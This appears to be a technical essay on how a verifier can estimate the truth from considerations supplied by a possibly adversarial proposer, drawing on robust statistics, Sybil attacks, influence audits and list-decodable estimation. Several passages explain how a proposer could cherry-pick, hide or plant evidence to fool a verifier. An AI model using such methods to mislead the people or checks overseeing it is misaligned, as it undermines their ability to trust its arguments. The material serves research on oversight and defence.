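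Mechanistic and sampling estimators can differ only slightly in method. In Winer's example of the Liouville function, the mechanistic estimator divides the sum of the calculated values by 2³⁰, while a sampling estimator would divide the same sum by the number of values calculated. If 10,000 points give 5,100 values of +1 and 4,900 of −1, the sampling estimate is 0.02 and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.0000002.

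Robust averaging breaks the rule in the same way as sampling, because it uses the centre of the considerations the verifier has seen as a guide to everything the verifier has not seen. Trimming and filtering change which considerations count towards that centre, but the method still draws conclusions about the unseen from the seen.

The rule guards against networks that training has shaped to look good. Winer allows ordinary sampling to learn which inputs the world will supply, because nobody has optimised the world to deceive (apart from possible data poisoning). By the same reasoning, a verifier should not extrapolate from arguments that a proposer selected, but it may extrapolate from a sample that no opponent influenced. Robust averaging deals with samples that contain both kinds of argument. The rule forbids it, but the reason for the rule is weaker when most of the sample is free of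 an opponent's influence.

An estimator can follow the rule without doing worse than sampling. Suppose a circuit's average output depends on 1,024 effectively random bits and the estimator has time to calculate only 512 of them. ARC recommends calculating those and counting each of the others as one half. The typical error is then about 0.011, compared with about 0.022 for 512 random draws with replacement. *Competing with sampling* and a later ARC post, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, describe mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on several families of random problems. But these methods require knowledge of the problem's structure, which the verifier of a policy argument rarely has.

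### Random draws and independent proposers

The best reply to these objections is that the verifier can control where its considerations come from. Winer's rule allows it to choose at random what to examine. Extrapolating from those random draws breaks the rule, but is justified because a large random sample is representative with high probability.

A verifier that draws considerations itself can also set ε, the maximum share that can come from the proposer. If it draws 400 and accepts at most 40 from the proposer, ε is about 9 per cent. Splitting one argument into ten does not raise this limit, because all ten count towards the 40.

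However, the verifier needs a list to draw from at random. The terms of a sum and the inputs of a circuit can be listed, but there is no list of all the considerations about a tunnel. A verifier who searches published reports will mostly find whatever people have repeated most often, and a proposer can influence that sample in advance by publishing the clay argument in many places.

The other option is to consult several proposers and count each one once, however many arguments it makes. Each proposer weighs its own arguments and submits one overall estimate. These estimates can be treated as data points because they are all of the same quantity. If at most five of eleven proposers are hostile, the median always lies within the range of the honest estimates.

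Proposers can then pose as several people instead of submitting more arguments. The same problem arises in computer networks that rely on a majority of honest machines. Jaffe, Malkhi and Pavlov note in *Limiting Duplicate Identities in Distributed Systems* that many such systems need the share of corrupted participants to stay below a limit, often one third, and that an attacker can exceed it by maintaining several identities. Douceur shows in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A court can vouch for the identities of the parties before it, but an anonymous online discussion has no such authority.

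Proposers with verified identities may still not be independent. In a related model of the news media by Levy and colleagues, one owner controls several outlets. Readers correctly judge how informative each outlet is but overlook the correlations between them, which the owner can exploit to manipulate readers' beliefs. The verifier therefore has to know who controls each proposer as well as how many proposers there are.

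Even independent proposers are of limited use if each has seen only some of the components. Suppose eleven proposers each add up a separate random batch of 900 terms from the 10,000-term sum and report the batch's total as their estimate. The median of the eleven totals has a typical error of about 0.9, hardly better than guessing zero. Adding the totals covers 9,900 terms and has a typical error of only 0.1, but one hostile proposer could shift the result by about 9 by reporting 900 positive terms.

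The verifier can avoid this choice if it has a list of the terms. It can assign each proposer 900 terms to calculate, then check the answers and add them up. Because the proposers don't choose the terms and the verifier can see if any are missing, it doesn't need a robust average.

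## What if the proposer can only leave things out?

If a verifier checks every consideration, the proposer can mislead only by leaving some out. When the baseline is all valid considerations, cherry-picking means choosing which subset of them to show. In statistical terms, the adversary can delete data points but cannot add or alter any. If it can delete only a small share of the data, even the plain average is fairly robust.

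### Resilience

The property that protects the average is resilience, the condition on the mean that the filter also relies on. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, call a set S of numbers (r, ε)-resilient around a value μ if every subset T that contains at least a share 1 − ε of S satisfies

|mean of T − μ| ≤ r

In higher dimensions, the left side is the distance between the two points. If the proposer deletes at most a share ε of S, the remainder is one of the subsets T, so its average lies within r of μ. The verifier can therefore use the ordinary average without working out what is missing.

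Removing one tail of a large standard normal sample does the most damage. Losing the top 10 per cent (everything above 1.28) moves the mean from 0 to −0.195 and the median to about −0.13, so the sample is (0.195, 0.1)-resilient around 0.

A proposer who shows only the top 10 per cent does far more damage and moves the mean to +1.75. The two figures are linked, because together the two parts of the sample must average zero:

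0.9 × (−0.195) + 0.1 × 1.755 ≈ 0

The small part therefore lies nine times as far from the centre as the large part. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, in general, the ratio is (1 − ε)/ε. Taking the median does not help a verifier who sees only the top tenth of the values, because the median of those values is 1.64.

Other distributions can be less resilient than the normal. If the verifier knows only the standard deviation σ, and the proposer shows a share p of the data, the average can move by up to

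σ × √((1 − p)/p)

A proposer can shift the mean by at most σ/3 if it hides a tenth of the values, and by at most 3σ if it shows only a tenth, where σ is the standard deviation of the full set. Both limits are reached when nine tenths of the values are −1/3 and one tenth are 3, which gives a mean of 0 and a σ of 1.

Resilience to deletion also limits the harm from planted points. Suppose a share ε of the data is planted. The verifier can look for any resilient subset that contains a share 1 − ε of the data, and take its average. This subset must overlap heavily with the honest data. Both are resilient, so both averages must be close to the average of the overlap. The error is at most twice the damage from deleting a share ε/(1 − ε) of the honest data, or about 0.43 for normal data with 10 per cent planted. Searching through all the subsets takes exponential time, so the filter looks for directions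 of high variance instead.

This protection applies to averages, so it works much better for noisy readings than for components of a sum. If a sum has 10,000 terms of ±0.01, a proposer who hides 1,000 positive terms lowers the average of the remaining terms by only about 0.001, but lowers their total by 10, which is ten times the standard deviation of the whole sum.

### Hiding values without altering them

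Deleting the whole top tenth means hiding some values every time they occur. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) introduced a milder adversary. Statisticians have studied it intensively in 2026 under the name *realisable contamination*. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) gives the simplest description. For each possible value x, the adversary chooses a probability h(x) between 0 and ε, and each data point with value x goes missing with that probability. The verifier sees the surviving values unaltered, plus a blank for each missing one.

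Every value has at least a 1 − ε chance of appearing. With ε = 0.1, an adversary can hide a tenth of the points in the upper tail but not all of them.

Income surveys fit this description. People with low or high incomes are less likely to respond, and in one survey that Ma and colleagues examine, the response rate ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent across income levels. Records similar to tax records showed what the people who did not respond actually earned. The gap of 25 percentage points corresponds to ε = 0.25, and the remaining non-response is unrelated to income.

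With ε = 0.1 and standard normal data, an adversary that can only leave points out can move the plain average by at most about 0.04. Its best strategy is to hide a tenth of the points on one side of the centre. The median moves slightly further, by up to 0.07.

A verifier who knows that the complete data are normal, and knows their variance, can do much better than either. With enough data, its error shrinks towards zero even if ε is above one half. If an adversary can plant arbitrary values, the verifier can neither drive its error to zero nor tolerate an ε above one half.

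The verifier gets this information from the tails. Suppose it must decide whether the true centre is 0 or 0.05. Near x = 1, the normal curve centred at 0.05 is about 5 per cent higher than the one centred at 0, and the adversary can disguise this by hiding a few points there. Near x = 3, it is 16 per cent higher. If the true centre is 0.05 and the adversary hides a tenth of the points near 3, about 4 per cent more remain than a centre of 0 would produce with nothing hidden. The adversary cannot create points to produce such an excess, so a large enough sample rules out 0.

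In general, two normal curves whose centres differ by δ differ in height at x by a factor of

e^(δx − δ²/2)

The adversary can hide a factor of up to 1/(1 − ε), so the difference is visible only beyond a distance of about ln(1/(1 − ε))/δ from the centre. The tables below give that distance and the share of normal data beyond it for ε = 0.1.

| Difference to detect (δ) | Where it becomes visible | Share of points beyond |
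|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 in 7 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 0.02 | 5.3 | 1 in 15 million |

The error due to hiding shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(ln n), where n is the number of data points. Going from a thousand to a million reduces it by a factor of about 1.4.

The median and the trimmed mean limit the influence of extreme values, so they cannot make use of the information in the tails. The verifier can use that information only if it knows what the tails would look like with nothing hidden, which is hard to know for arguments. If it knows only that the variance is finite, some error remains however much data it gets, although hiding data still does less harm than planting it. For small ε, Ma and colleagues find that the remaining error is of order εσ, compared with √ε × σ when the adversary can write anything. At ε = 0.1, this is roughly 0.1σ instead of 0.3σ.

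It also matters that the limit applies to each value separately. Suppose the adversary could instead hide any 10 per cent of the data, including an entire tail. Normal curves centred at 0 and 0.25 share 90 per cent of their area. The adversary can hide the surplus low values if the true centre is 0, or the surplus high values if it is 0.25. The verifier sees the same data either way, so its estimate must be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of the two cases. The median's worst error under such deletion is almost exactly 0.125, so no estimator can do much better.

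### The cost of computing the answer

With many linked quantities, the verifier would have to inspect the tails in every direction, which is as impractical as computing the Tukey median. Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, compare what the data allow with what fast algorithms can achieve. For a fixed ε and d normally distributed quantities, reaching an error of ρ takes roughly

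d × e^(1/ρ²) data points with unlimited computing power, and d^(1/ρ²) with a fast algorithm

For 100 quantities and an error of 0.5, these formulas give about 5,500 and 100 million, ignoring constants. The second figure is based on lower bounds for the main known families of algorithms, including the query algorithms for which the last part of the filter's error was also hard to remove.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas similarly show that an adversary who only hides points can set up the hidden-direction problem that limited the filter. They also give an algorithm that comes close to the resulting limit.

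The verifier's difficulty depends on the task. For predicting one quantity from the others by linear regression, Verchand and colleagues show that a simple, fast method comes close to the best possible accuracy, even when the chance of hiding a case depends on all its values.

### When the verifier cannot count what is missing

In this model, the verifier can count the blanks to learn how many items it has not seen. Suppose a policy gets a score from 0 to 10 on each of ten considerations, and the average is 6. If one more consideration exists, the full average lies between 5.5 (if the hidden score is 0) and 6.4 (if it is 10). If ninety more exist, it lies between 0.6 and 9.6. Without blanks, the verifier might not know how many are hidden, and it could then conclude almost nothing about the full average from the ten scores without further assumptions.

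Canonne, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Mean Testing under Truncation*, study a case of this kind. Values in some region never appear, and nothing marks their absence. The verifier must decide whether the centre of normal data in d dimensions is at 0 or at least α away, when the region contains a share ε of the data. If it knows the region, about √d points are enough. If it does not, three things can happen:

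- When α is well above ε, about √d points are still enough.
- In a narrow band just above ε, the requirement jumps to about d points. For ε = 0.01, the band runs from about 0.01 to 0.02, ignoring constants.
- When α is below ε, no amount of data is enough.

Knowing what kind of consideration the proposer leaves out can therefore be more useful than having any number of further considerations. That knowledge might come from a model of the proposer's motives, which a later section discusses.

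Even a verifier who can count the missing items may not know which are missing by accident and which by design. Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data*, work out how much this ignorance widens the verifier's error bars when the data are normal and a fixed share is in fact missing purely by accident. If the verifier knows this, the width of the error bars shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of items. If the verifier has to allow for deliberate hiding of unknown extent, the width shrinks only like 1/√(ln n). With 10,000 items, these are 0.01 and 0.33, ignoring constants. If the verifier also doesn't know the spread of the data, the width stops shrinking altogether.

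The estimate itself is affected much less. The 2024 paper shows that an estimator can adapt to an unknown ε with only a small increase in error. The verifier mainly loses the ability to say how good its estimate is. This also puts an honest proposer at a disadvantage, because the verifier cannot tell accidental gaps from deliberate ones.

### Reading a random part of a larger pool

So far it has made little difference whether the adversary sees the data before acting, because it can plan in advance to hide everything above 1.28. Statisticians call an adversary *oblivious* if it must commit to a plan before anyone draws the sample, and *adaptive* if it can look at the sample first.

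For some questions, an adversary gains a great advantage by seeing the sample before deleting from it. Suppose you estimate how many different tickets an urn contains by drawing one at a time and putting it back. With a million tickets, a few thousand draws will include several repeats, and the number of repeats gives a good estimate. An adaptive adversary can delete the few repeats and make the urn look far larger. An oblivious one does not know which tickets will repeat. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that for m possible tickets, about √m draws are enough against an oblivious deleter, but about m are needed against an adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors.

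Their main theorem gives a general defence for any estimator that uses n items and is robust to an oblivious adversary. The verifier collects a much larger pool, lets the adaptive adversary corrupt it, and then runs the estimator on n items picked from it at random. The adaptive adversary then has almost no advantage over an oblivious one. In the urn example, a large enough pool contains many copies of every ticket, and the adversary cannot tell which of them will turn up as repeats among the items the verifier reads.

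The proof shows that an oblivious adversary can imitate an adaptive one by choosing its plan at random. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the adversary may change half of them. An adaptive adversary sees the tosses first and can make them all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes. An oblivious adversary can produce the same mixture of outcomes by tossing a coin to choose between "all heads" and "all tails", though no single plan made in advance would do so. An estimator that withstands every plan also withstands a random choice among them.

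The theorem covers adding, deleting and altering, but it assumes that the pool starts as independent draws from one distribution, that the adversary's limit applies to the pool as a whole, and that the random choice comes after the adversary has acted. For a deleting adversary, the proof also needs a pool of order n⁴/η⁴, where η is the largest change the verifier will tolerate in the probability of any outcome. For n = 100 and η = 0.1, that is a trillion items, ignoring constants. The urn example shows that some problems do require a much larger pool, though not necessarily one that large.

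A verifier could request more considerations than it reads and choose at random which to read. This would prevent the proposer from tailoring its omissions to the ones that will be read, but the sample would still have whatever bias those omissions gave the full set. For example, an auditor might ask a company for 10,000 invoices and read 100 at random. If the company's invoice sizes are normally distributed and it withholds the largest tenth, the auditor's average will still be about 0.2 standard deviations too low.

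The auditor also needs some assurance that the company withheld at most a tenth. If invoices are numbered consecutively, the auditor can see when some are missing, but arguments have no such numbering. If the proposer compiles the pool and nobody can check that it is complete, asking for a larger pool does not limit the share the proposer has left out.

### Audits by removal

A verifier can at least check how much its conclusion depends on a few of the items it has. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) introduces a way to find a small set of data points whose removal would reverse a result.

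Trying every set is impractical because a sample of 400 points has more than a billion subsets of four, which would take over 33 years to test at one second each. Broderick, Giordano and Meager instead give every point a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the result changes as each weight falls. This rate of change is the influence function applied to the actual data. They rank the points by influence, drop the most influential ones and run the analysis again without them. If the result reverses, they know that dropping those points is enough, although a smaller set may exist.

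They tried this on a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original analysis estimated that access to loans changed household business profit by −4.55 dollars every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing a single household changed the estimate to +0.4. Removing 15 households, less than 0.1 per cent of the sample, changed it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. The original estimate was not significant, so its sign was uncertain, but few readers would have expected removing 15 households to produce a significant benefit. Other results they checked survived the removal of 5 or even 10 per cent of the data.

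Ordinary error bars do not measure this weakness, because they shrink as the sample grows, while the effect of removing a fixed share of the data does not. If the influences are normally distributed, the formula of Broderick and colleagues implies that removing the worst 1 per cent of 10,000 points can bring an estimate to zero from 2.7 standard errors away, or from 27 standard errors away with a million points.

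A search that finds no damaging set does not prove that none exists. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) provides an algorithm that can certify that no removal of a given number of points would overturn a linear regression's result. Rubinstein and Hopkins ran it on well-known economic data sets with hundreds of variables and tens of thousands of observations. According to *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025), the certified limits hold without assumptions about the data, but it is an open question whether they stay close to the true effect when the regression is fragile.

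It is less clear what to do with a fragile result. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) gives the example of a finding that rugged terrain hinders economic development except in Africa. If two small island nations account for the exception, their data may be errors or the best evidence available. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding fragile results and suggest treating them as less likely to hold in slightly different populations.

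Proposers can run the same audit before they show anything. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes a search that handles millions of observations on a single processor thread, and warns that someone could use it to choose which records to remove. A proposer with the complete Mexican data could have dropped the 15 households and presented the rest.

The verifier's audit cannot recover values the proposer left out, because it can only test further removals from what the proposer has shown. Suppose a proposer has 10,000 standard normal values, whose average is about 0, and shows only the highest 1,000. Their average is about 1.75 and the lowest is about 1.28. Whichever values the verifier removes, the average of the rest will be at least about 1.28, so the verifier will find that no removal can make the result negative.

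## What can be done when most arguments come from the adversary?

A verifier that searches widely may still find that most of its considerations come from people with a stake in the answer. The guarantees against planted data all required an honest majority. With an honest minority, the verifier can't count on a single answer, but it can often narrow the possibilities to a short list and then choose from it using a few considerations it trusts.

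### Four identical clusters

Suppose a verifier has 10,000 estimates of the cost of a tunnel, and a quarter of them are honest. The honest ones follow a normal distribution around 200 million pounds, with a standard deviation of 1 million. A proposer controls the other 7,500 and uses them to create three more normally distributed groups of the same size and spread, centred on 100, 300 and 400 million.

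The verifier sees four clusters of the same size and shape. If the true cost had been 300 million, the proposer could have produced the same data by planting the other three clusters instead. The safest single answer is 250 million, which is wrong by 150 million if the true cost is 100 million or 400 million. A verifier who picks one cluster at random will pick a wrong one three times in four. Collecting more estimates does not help if the proposer keeps supplying three quarters of them.

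If the honest share is α, an adversary can build about 1/α such clusters. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that even an algorithm given the exact distribution of the whole data set could not identify the honest cluster.

The adversary can't build many more clusters than that. Each copy must be about as large as the honest group, or the verifier could rule it out by its size. If the honest share is one quarter, the adversary can build only three copies.

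### A short list with one good answer

*List-decodable estimation* returns a short list of candidates and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. The name comes from coding theory, where a decoder that receives a badly garbled message can return several possible originals. Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced the idea in 2008 for clustering problems. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gave the first efficient method for estimating averages in many dimensions.

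For the tunnel, the list would be roughly 100, 200, 300 and 400 million. That may be all the verifier needs. If the budget is 80 million, for example, all four candidates lead to the same decision.

The method works because planted points close to the honest points can shift the honest cluster's centre only a little, while those far away form a separate group. That group gets its own place on the list and doesn't change the honest candidate.

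Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, worked out how small the best candidate's error can be when the list has about 1/α entries. Ignoring constants, the errors are:

| Honest data | Lasting error | At α = 1/4 | At α = 1/100 | At α = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ/√α | 2σ | 10σ | 100σ |
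| Bounded fourth moments | 1/α^(1/4) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Normal, variance 1 | √ln(1/α) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

These errors do not depend on the number of dimensions, but they grow without limit as the share of honest points shrinks. The first row reflects how little a small group affects the variance. If the honest points are 1 per cent of the data and lie 10 standard deviations from the rest, they add only about 1 to the variance in that direction, so a variance check can miss them.

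Higher powers of the distances reveal such a group more clearly, so the error is smaller when the verifier knows more about the honest data. Using them takes more computing time and more data. For normal data, Diakonikolas and colleagues give a series of algorithms that approach the limit in the last row, but their running time is a power of the dimension, and the exponent grows as the error falls. They also prove that query algorithms, the class that includes most filters, probably cannot avoid this growth.

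### A filter that splits the data

The ordinary filter removes points that lie far from the middle of the data in a suspicious direction. When most points are planted, the points near the middle may be planted too, or there may be no points there. In the tunnel example, the median is near 250 million, where nobody's estimate lies.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart therefore introduced the *multifilter*, which can return several overlapping subsets of the data, at least one of which is cleaner than the original. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version for normal data with variance 1 in every direction. It finds a direction in which the data vary too much, then either removes outlying points or splits the data into overlapping subsets.

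The algorithm prunes if nearly all the points lie within one fairly short interval. The true centre must then lie in that interval too, because a substantial number of honest points fall on each side of the centre. Points far outside the interval are almost certainly planted, so the algorithm removes them.

Otherwise, it picks a cut-off x and forms two sets:

points above x − m, and points below x + m, with m = 10√ln(1/α)

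For an honest share of one quarter, the margin m is about 11.8 standard deviations. The first set keeps almost every honest point if the true centre is above x, and the second set does if the centre is below x. The algorithm continues with both sets, so the verifier doesn't need to know which case holds.

A cut at 250 million puts the clusters at 100 and 200 million in one set and those at 300 and 400 million in the other. Splitting each set again separates all four clusters. Each cluster now has a normal variance, so the algorithm puts its mean on the list. A cut at 200 million would run through the middle of the honest cluster, but the margin would put the whole cluster in both sets.

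Splitting could produce too many overlapping sets, so the algorithm splits a set only if the squares of the two new sizes add up to no more than the square of the old one. The cut at 250 million satisfies this rule, since 5,000² + 5,000² is half of 10,000². At the end, only sets with at least 1,250 points, half the size of the honest group, matter. The rule allows at most 10,000²/1,250² = 64 of these. A last step merges candidates that lie close together and leaves a number proportional to 1/α.

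*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) later simplified this by postponing the splitting. Its algorithm filters the data until only about 1/α directions still have a large variance, then finds all the clusters at once within those directions. For n points in d dimensions, it takes about nd/α steps, plus a term that matters only when α is very small. The fastest known method for sorting uncorrupted data into 1/α well-separated groups takes about as long, so protecting against a hostile majority adds little computing time.

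### More accuracy for a longer list

Until 2025, every known method left an error of more than one standard deviation, even for normal data. With a list whose length is only a power of 1/α, that is unavoidable. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked whether a longer list could contain a better candidate. They proved that it can, for normal data with variance 1. To guarantee a candidate within ρ of the truth, the list needs about

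e^(c × ln²(1/α)/ρ²)

entries, where c is a constant. The length does not depend on the number of dimensions, and no method can improve on the formula except by reducing c.

Halving the error ρ raises the length of the list to the fourth power. When a quarter of the data is honest and there are enough dimensions, the lower bound of Chen and colleagues requires at least 200 candidates for an error of 0.1 and more than 10²⁶⁰ for an error of 0.01.

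Their proof shows how an adversary forces such a long list. Half of all the data forms one normal cluster around 0. The honest quarter might be centred there, or at 0.2 along one of the axes. A quarter of the data centred at 0.2 would fit inside the large cluster except beyond about 3.6 on that axis, where the adversary adds a few points to make up the difference. This takes so few points that the adversary can repeat it along a great many axes. Each axis then has its own plausible centre, and no single candidate is within 0.1 of two of them.

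Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm whose running time, for a fixed honest share α and error ρ, is polynomial in the number of dimensions. The degree of the polynomial is about ln²(1/α)/ρ², which is 192 for an honest share of one quarter and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants. The result is useful mainly for showing how much information the data contain.

### Choosing with a few trusted points

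Charikar and colleagues also introduced *semi-verified learning*, in which the verifier has a large untrusted set and a small number of trusted points drawn from the same distribution as the honest ones. About log m trusted points are enough to choose among m well-separated candidates.

Chen and colleagues describe a simple way to choose. For each pair of candidates that are not close together, the verifier projects the trusted points onto the line through both and checks which candidate is nearer to the average of the projections. With enough trusted points, a candidate near the truth will almost certainly win all its comparisons. The verifier can return any candidate that never loses, because one far from the truth would have lost to the one near it.

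Suppose each consideration bears on 100 linked quantities, with a variance of 1 in every direction. One trusted point is a poor estimate of the true centre, since it typically lies about 10 away. It can still help choose between two candidates, because its typical error along the line between them is only 1. If one candidate is almost exactly right and the others are at least 6 away from it, the trusted point lies closer to a given wrong candidate about 0.13 per cent of the time. With three wrong candidates, the risk of choosing wrongly is below half a per cent.

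The verifier could also ignore the untrusted data and average its k trusted points, which gives a typical error of √(100/k). When a quarter of the data is honest and the verifier knows only that the honest variance is at most 1, the list method leaves an error of about 2. Averaging 25 trusted points is equally accurate, so the untrusted data save the verifier at most about 25 checks, ignoring constants. They would save about 2,500 checks with 10,000 linked quantities, but they save almost none with one quantity, unless the trusted reading is much less precise than the honest readings in the untrusted data.

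The long lists of Chen and colleagues require more trusted points, on the order of ln L/ρ² for a list of length L. Averaging trusted points alone takes about d/ρ² for d quantities. With an honest share of one quarter and an error of 0.1, the list is therefore worthwhile only for more than about 200 quantities, again ignoring constants.

### Checking a few arguments

In the equivalent setting for arguments, a verifier receives many considerations, mostly from an untrusted proposer, and fully investigates a few questions that it chooses itself. In the tunnel example, it could commission one independent survey. If the survey gives a cost of 201 million, the verifier can discard three of the four clusters.

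The verifier must choose for itself what to investigate. Confirming that some of the proposer's considerations are valid does not give it trusted points in the required sense, because cherry-picked considerations would also pass that check. A substantial share of the pile must also be honest. If the proposer wrote all of it, the survey is the only evidence the verifier has.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, study a model closer to this situation. There are n claims, each true or false, and many reviewers. Each reviewer judges r claims picked at random, and the verifier learns the truth about a few random claims.

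Suppose r is 2 and the honest reviewers never make mistakes. Any two claims have four possible combinations of verdicts. If more than a quarter of the reviewers are honest, more than a quarter of those who judged a given pair report the correct combination. The verifier can therefore rule out every combination that a quarter or fewer reported, and each pair always has at least one such combination. Doing this for every pair leaves only a few substantially different ways to label all the claims. The number of checks needed to choose among them does not depend on n.

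If honest reviewers misjudge each claim with probability p, the honest share must satisfy

α > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ

If reviewers make no mistakes, the threshold is 1/4 when each reviewer judges two claims, 1/8 for three and 1/1,024 for ten. A mistake rate of 10 per cent raises the threshold for ten claims to about 1/357. At the threshold, the dishonest reviewers can make every combination of judgements equally common, so the reviews contain no information. An honest share of exactly one quarter is therefore useless with two claims per reviewer but sufficient with three.

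The drawback is that the method needs on the order of nʳ reviewers. For 1,000 claims and three claims per reviewer, that is about a billion. Meister and Valiant suggest applying the method to large collections of customer preferences or medical records, but few debates produce that much data.

Checks can also identify unreliable sources. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) describes an algorithm that collects labels from a crowd of mostly hostile workers. When the votes suggest that the majority may be wrong, it uses a trusted check and drops the workers who gave the wrong label, so hostile workers must label correctly to stay in the crowd. A verifier could likewise drop proposers who make false claims, but this wouldn't catch those who only cherry-pick true ones.

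### Where the method fails

Trusted checks help only if the candidates differ on the facts the verifier checks. Suppose two candidate accounts of a minimum-wage rise agree on employment, hours and prices but differ on profits. A verifier who can investigate only the first three cannot tell which account is right. A proposer that knows which facts are easy to check can make its planted cluster match the truth on all of them.

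Choosing the checks at random, after the proposer has submitted its considerations, makes this harder. If two candidates disagree about 10 per cent of the claims, 20 random checks miss every disagreement only 12 per cent of the time, but this rises to 82 per cent if they disagree about 1 per cent of the claims.

Meister and Valiant give an extreme case. Suppose there are 1,000 claims, each reviewer judges three of them, and the verifier can establish only that no three claims are all false. Then at most two claims are false, but they could be any two, and the verifier would have to check nearly every claim to find them. Meister and Valiant measure the share of claims labelled correctly, so labelling all 1,000 true is an excellent answer by their measure, but it is a bad answer if the proposer's whole case depends on the two false claims.

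The method also requires the honest considerations to cluster around the right answer, and the components of a sum do not. In the earlier sum of 10,000 terms, each term is +0.01 or −0.01, so the values form two clusters and the true average lies between them, near 0. With an honest share of one quarter, the guarantee for data with limited variance allows an error of about 0.02 in the average. This is an error of 200 in the total, which can never be further from zero than 100. Trusted terms do not help either, since about half will fall in each cluster.

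Honest data can share a pattern other than a cluster. *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* (Raghavendra and Yau, 2019) assumes that the honest examples follow one linear rule, such as a fixed change in employment for each dollar added to the minimum wage. Its algorithm returns a list of candidate rules, one of them close to the true rule, even when most examples are planted. This guarantee requires the honest examples to vary in every direction. If all the honest studies looked at a wage rise of the same size, they would provide no evidence about the effect of a larger one, and the proposer could supply whatever answer it liked.

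## How much genuine evidence does robustness throw away?

If an estimator uses only the content of the considerations, an adversary's contribution has the same effect as a genuine discovery with the same content. Any limit on the damage a small hostile group can do therefore also limits what an equally small honest group can teach the verifier.

### The limit applies to honest evidence too

Write f(S) for the estimate that a rule gives for a set S of considerations, and suppose the rule offers this protection:

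|f(S′) − f(S)| ≤ Δ for every S′ that differs from S in at most k considerations

Suppose k genuine discoveries replace k considerations in S. The estimate still moves by at most Δ, because the bound applies to any replacement of k considerations, regardless of who makes it.

The verifier's estimates from S and S′ differ by at most Δ. If the right answer is θ₁ when the honest evidence is S and θ₂ when it is S′, the errors in the two cases therefore add up to at least |θ₁ − θ₂| − Δ. For example, replacing 100 of 1,000 standard normal readings moves the median by at most about 0.25. The same limit applies even if the 100 new readings come from a far better instrument and all equal 3. If 3 is correct, the verifier is wrong by about 2.75 or more.

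The verifier can wait for more evidence, since 501 readings of 3 would move the median to 3. It can also use information other than the readings, such as which instrument is better or whether a proof passes a checker.

### The error that no estimator can avoid

The earlier argument, in which contamination makes two bell curves identical, also gives a minimum for the verifier's worst-case error. If two normal curves have standard deviation 1 and centres 0.28 apart, about 11 per cent of the area under each curve lies above the other. When honest readings make up 90 per cent of the sample, this surplus is 0.9 × 0.11, or about a tenth of the sample, which is the share the adversary may plant. In each case the adversary can make the two mixtures identical by planting readings that match the other curve's surplus. The verifier must then give the same estimate in both cases, so in one of them it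 is wrong by at least 0.14, half the distance between the centres.

For a general ε, the unavoidable error is the x that solves

(1 − ε) · Φ(x) = 1/2

This equation also gave the median's error under planted data, so with enough data no rule has a better worst case than the median. When ε is small, x is about √(π/2) × ε, or 1.25ε. If the adversary can replace readings instead of only adding them, the figure doubles to about 2.5ε. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives bounds for the median in finite samples, including when the planted share approaches one half.

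An error of 0.14 is also the typical error of a plain average of 51 honest readings. A verifier who allows for 10 per cent planted data can therefore never guarantee better accuracy than that, even with a million readings. If the verifier allows for only 1 per cent, the best accuracy they can guarantee is that of a plain average of about 6,200 honest readings.

If all million readings happen to be honest, their median will be within a few thousandths of the truth, but the verifier will have no grounds for claiming that accuracy.

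### The cost when nobody cheats

With honest normal data of variance 1, the median of n readings has a variance of about π/(2n), compared with 1/n for the mean. The mean's variance divided by the median's, 2/π or about 64 per cent, is the median's *efficiency*. The median needs about 1,571 readings to be as precise as the mean of 1,000. It is less precise because it uses only which side of the centre each reading falls on, not how far away it is.

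Huber's estimator keeps most of that information. Statisticians often set its limit c to 1.345 standard deviations because that gives 95 per cent efficiency. The table compares each rule's loss of efficiency with the protection it gave when a tenth of the sample was planted at +50 and the right answer was 0.

| Rule | Efficiency on honest normal data | Estimate with 10% planted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 5 |
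| Huber's estimator, c = 1.345 | 95% | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 94% | 0.21 |
| Median | 64% | 0.14 |
| Median of means, many blocks of four | 64% | 0.36 |

Most of the protection therefore requires giving up little evidence. Moving from the mean to Huber's estimator is equivalent to discarding 5 per cent of the data, and it cuts the error from 5 to 0.18. Going on to the median is equivalent to discarding another 31 per cent, and it cuts the error by only another 0.04.

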